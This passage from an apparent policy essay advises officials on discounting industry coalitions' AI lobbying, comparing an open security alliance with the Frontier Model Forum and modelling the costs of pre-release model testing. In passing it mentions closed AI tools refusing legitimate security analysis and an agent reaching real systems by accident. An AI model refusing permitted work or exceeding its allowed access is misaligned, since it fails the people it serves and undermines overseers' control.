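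Officials weighing policy advice would do better to group members by what each would gain from the particular request. Almost every member would gain from cheaper open models or be unaffected. Microsoft and Amazon, which have stakes in closed labs, are among the few with much to lose. Members' interests differ more on incident reporting, since some would have to report their own failures and others would sell the reporting tools. An official can therefore give more weight to the alliance's agreement on incident reporting than to its agreement on open weights.

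The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* attributes Anthropic's absence from the alliance to Amodei's worries about people turning open models into weapons. His July statement expresses those worries, but it discusses the open letter and never mentions the alliance.

### The same test for the Frontier Model Forum

| | Open Secure AI Alliance | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
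| Who may join | Industry, researchers and governments | Firms that develop or deploy frontier models at scale |
| Who pays | Not stated on its home page | Members, through fees |
| Who controls it | Linux Foundation as host; no voting rules on its home page | A board of members' representatives |
| Who is missing | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; most customers | Small developers, most security vendors, customers |

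The Forum is easier to understand and less balanced, because all six members develop or deploy frontier models. It would fail a one-third limit under almost any grouping, and its requirement of three years of financial support is the kind of barrier ANSI restricts. Neither group has to meet ANSI's criteria, because neither writes American national standards. The Forum also claims to represent only its members.

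The Forum's members have more varied interests on some questions than its membership rules suggest. Meta has published open-weight models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that run them. If all six members supported a narrow law on distillation, an official would learn more than if only Anthropic and OpenAI did. But she would need to know that each member had agreed, and testimony by the Forum's director doesn't show that.

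The Forum and the Linux Foundation are both business leagues under US tax law. They publish yearly returns that show their total income, but they don't have to name the companies that paid it, so an official who wants to know how much of the alliance's budget comes from NVIDIA will have to ask.

### A procedure

Balance and disclosure tell an official about the speaker. She still has to decide what to do with the request, and the evidence in the earlier sections suggests six steps:

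1. Split the statement into facts, values and requests. Someone can test a fact. A value, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of competition, is for elected officials to choose.
2. Write down who would gain and who would lose from each request, including people who belong to no coalition. Doing this before looking at the signatures makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards.
3. Ask what the coalition would say if the fact were false. If it would say the same thing, its statement should hardly change her belief, as the rule for updating odds implies.
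4. Find out what a party with the opposite interest concedes, and look for a test that neither side paid for.
5. Separate useful tools from the policy that comes with them. A scanner that finds flaws works equally well whether or not its maker is right about regulation.
6. Where the evidence is thin, choose a narrow rule that she can reverse, and decide in advance what evidence would change it.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a government can later lift a restriction on publishing them. This favours delaying publication when the model would give attackers a new ability, but not when they can already download equally capable models.

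### Open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities"

The alliance's founding statement, which makes this request, mixes claims of several kinds.

| Part of the statement | Kind | Support from outside the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tools blocked Hugging Face's analysis, and an open model did the work | Fact | OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face used open models; other research found similar refusals |
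| Misuse is "not unique to open systems" | Fact | True, but the UK AI Security Institute found that users can easily strip open models' safeguards |
| Blanket restrictions would weaken defence | Forecast | Likely for organisations that can't send their data elsewhere; unmeasured for the rest |
| A few closed providers should not hold so much power | Value | Officials have to decide |
| Policy should treat open models as assets | Request | – |

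The phrase is a label that can't be true or false of open models in general, because a criminal can plan an attack with the same model that a hospital uses to investigate one. It also has no fixed legal meaning. Officials could read it as a preference for open models when agencies buy software, a presumption against restricting them, or an exemption from liability, and these would have very different effects.

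Chipmakers, hosting companies and developers of open models would gain from any of these readings, and closed labs would lose. Victims of misuse could also lose, and nobody in the alliance represents them. NVIDIA would almost certainly make the request even if open models gave attackers the greater advantage, because it would sell the chips either way. Its endorsement therefore adds very little to the evidence from the Hugging Face incident.

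A concession from the other side is stronger evidence. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the compute to run it. Such models compete with his company's products, so he had a commercial reason not to praise them. He did not extend this praise to models with dangerous capabilities, and no independent test supports the alliance's request for those models.

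The case for the alliance's tools does not depend on this argument. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format for model weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code when someone opens it. HPE works on a system that lets programs prove their identity to one another, so an agent can reach only what its owner has authorised. Both protect closed models as well as open ones, and engineers can test whether they work.

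The proposed incident exchange, called SAFE, is also worth having on its own. Under the draft, reviewers would study confidential incident reports and turn repeated failures into tests and recommended controls. For an agent that reached real systems by accident, the controls might include blocking network access by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends that no vendor or industry segment control the findings, and compares SAFE with NASA's aviation reporting system.

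NASA runs the aviation safety reporting system, and it neither sells aircraft nor punishes pilots. This suggests that if a similarly disinterested body ran SAFE, a government could join without endorsing anything the alliance says about open weights.

A fair amount of the request is still justified after discounting for commercial self-interest. Officials have good reason to reject a ban on open models as a class, let defenders run capable models on their own machines, and pay for shared test tools, but not to promise that they will treat every future open model as an asset. A narrow version of the request would protect models that add no dangerous ability to what is already available, and postpone a decision on the others until someone has tested them.

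### Mandatory testing of capable models

Anthropic's request for testing covers "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and Amodei describes the idea as close to a consensus. Even if he is right, companies that agree on testing in general can still disagree about which models to test, who should test them and what happens to a model that fails, and his statement leaves most of these questions open.

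The independent tests showed that the factual basis is fairly strong for hacking and weaker for biology. How long to delay a useful model for testing is partly a question of values, though some arithmetic can narrow the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a new open model would bring benefits worth 100 in its first year. There is a chance p that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes harm worth 1,000. A test takes three months, which costs a quarter of the benefits, and it catches 80% of dangerous models without raising false alarms. On average, the two policies are worth:

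release now = 100 − 1,000p

test first = 75 × (1 − 0.8p) − 200p = 75 − 260p

Testing first is better if p is above about 3.4%, or above about 1.1% if the test takes one month. If a lab estimates p at 20% and a chipmaker estimates it at 5%, both estimates support testing, so an official doesn't have to settle exactly how dangerous the model is or which company is exaggerating.

The same calculation shows why a rule made in good faith might be stricter for open models. Suppose a closed developer can withdraw a dangerous model soon enough to limit the harm to 200. Testing first is then better only if p is above 25%. This is a legitimate security reason to test open models at a lower level of suspicion. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, which doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but an official should get independent estimates of the harm and of how quickly a closed developer could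 act.

Anthropic's request for testing deserves more credit than its complaints about distillation, because Anthropic would also have to pay for tests of its own models. It might still ask for testing even if testing were useless, since testing could remove some of its cheapest competitors.

NVIDIA has the opposite interest. Its founding statement calls for "rigorous evaluation" alongside openness, but doesn't say that the evaluation should be compulsory or that a bad result should stop a release. The two companies therefore agree that someone should test open models but disagree about what should follow. The alliance wants governments to fund shared datasets and attack simulators, which could supply the tests that Anthropic wants governments to require.

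Requiring a test is a smaller step than giving a regulator power to block a release, and officials can take the smaller step first. What survives of Anthropic's request is roughly this:

- Developers must have their most capable models tested for cyber and biological risks before release, and give the results to the government.
- Officials, with advice from people outside the labs, decide which models the rule covers and revise the threshold as older abilities become widely available.
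- Testers examine open models with their safeguards removed, because some users will remove them.
- The government pays for tests of models from small developers.
- Officials may delay a release only for results they have listed in advance, and the rule expires after two years unless legislators renew it.

Developers could at first be required only to report alignment test results, with no power for anyone to delay a release until testers agree on what counts as failing. If the government paid, Anthropic would lose part of its commercial advantage, but the security benefit would remain. Like any national rule, the reporting requirement would not reach a model trained secretly abroad.

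### Objections

An official with forty submissions and a deadline can't work through all six steps for each, but she can skip most of them when a request would be sensible even if the coalition's facts were wrong, as with money for public test datasets. An agency can also shift the work to submitters by requiring them to list their factual claims, the evidence for each, who drafted the submission and which members would gain. The FTC asked for evidence in this way during its repair inquiry, and it was informative that the replies contained little.

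Expertise is harder to replace. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it cut off the office's funding in 1995. An official without expert help may apply the steps badly, for example by mistaking a rehearsed concession for a real one. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials make better decisions when they follow this kind of procedure. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving staff old disputes with the names removed and comparing those who used the steps with those who did not.

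Independent experts have funders too. Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported both Epoch AI and Redwood Research, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that either group's findings are wrong, but officials who ask about NVIDIA's money should ask about this as well. They should also avoid treating testers with the same funder as fully independent of each other. If two testers are each wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only 4% of the time. If a shared funder leads them into exactly the same errors, both are wrong 20% of the time, and the second test adds no information. Tests that anyone can repeat reduce this problem, because a critic with a different funder can rerun them.

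Heavy discounting could also discourage the people who know most from sharing what they know. Suppose it costs a company 5 to run a test and share the results, and the company gains 20 if the official grants its request. If good results raise the chance of that by 40 percentage points, the company expects to gain 8, so it runs the test. If the official halves the weight she gives to everything the company sends, the expected gain falls to 4, which is less than the test costs, and she never sees the results. She would do better to discount heavily only the claims she can't check and give full credit to evidence she can, so that the company has a good reason to send it.
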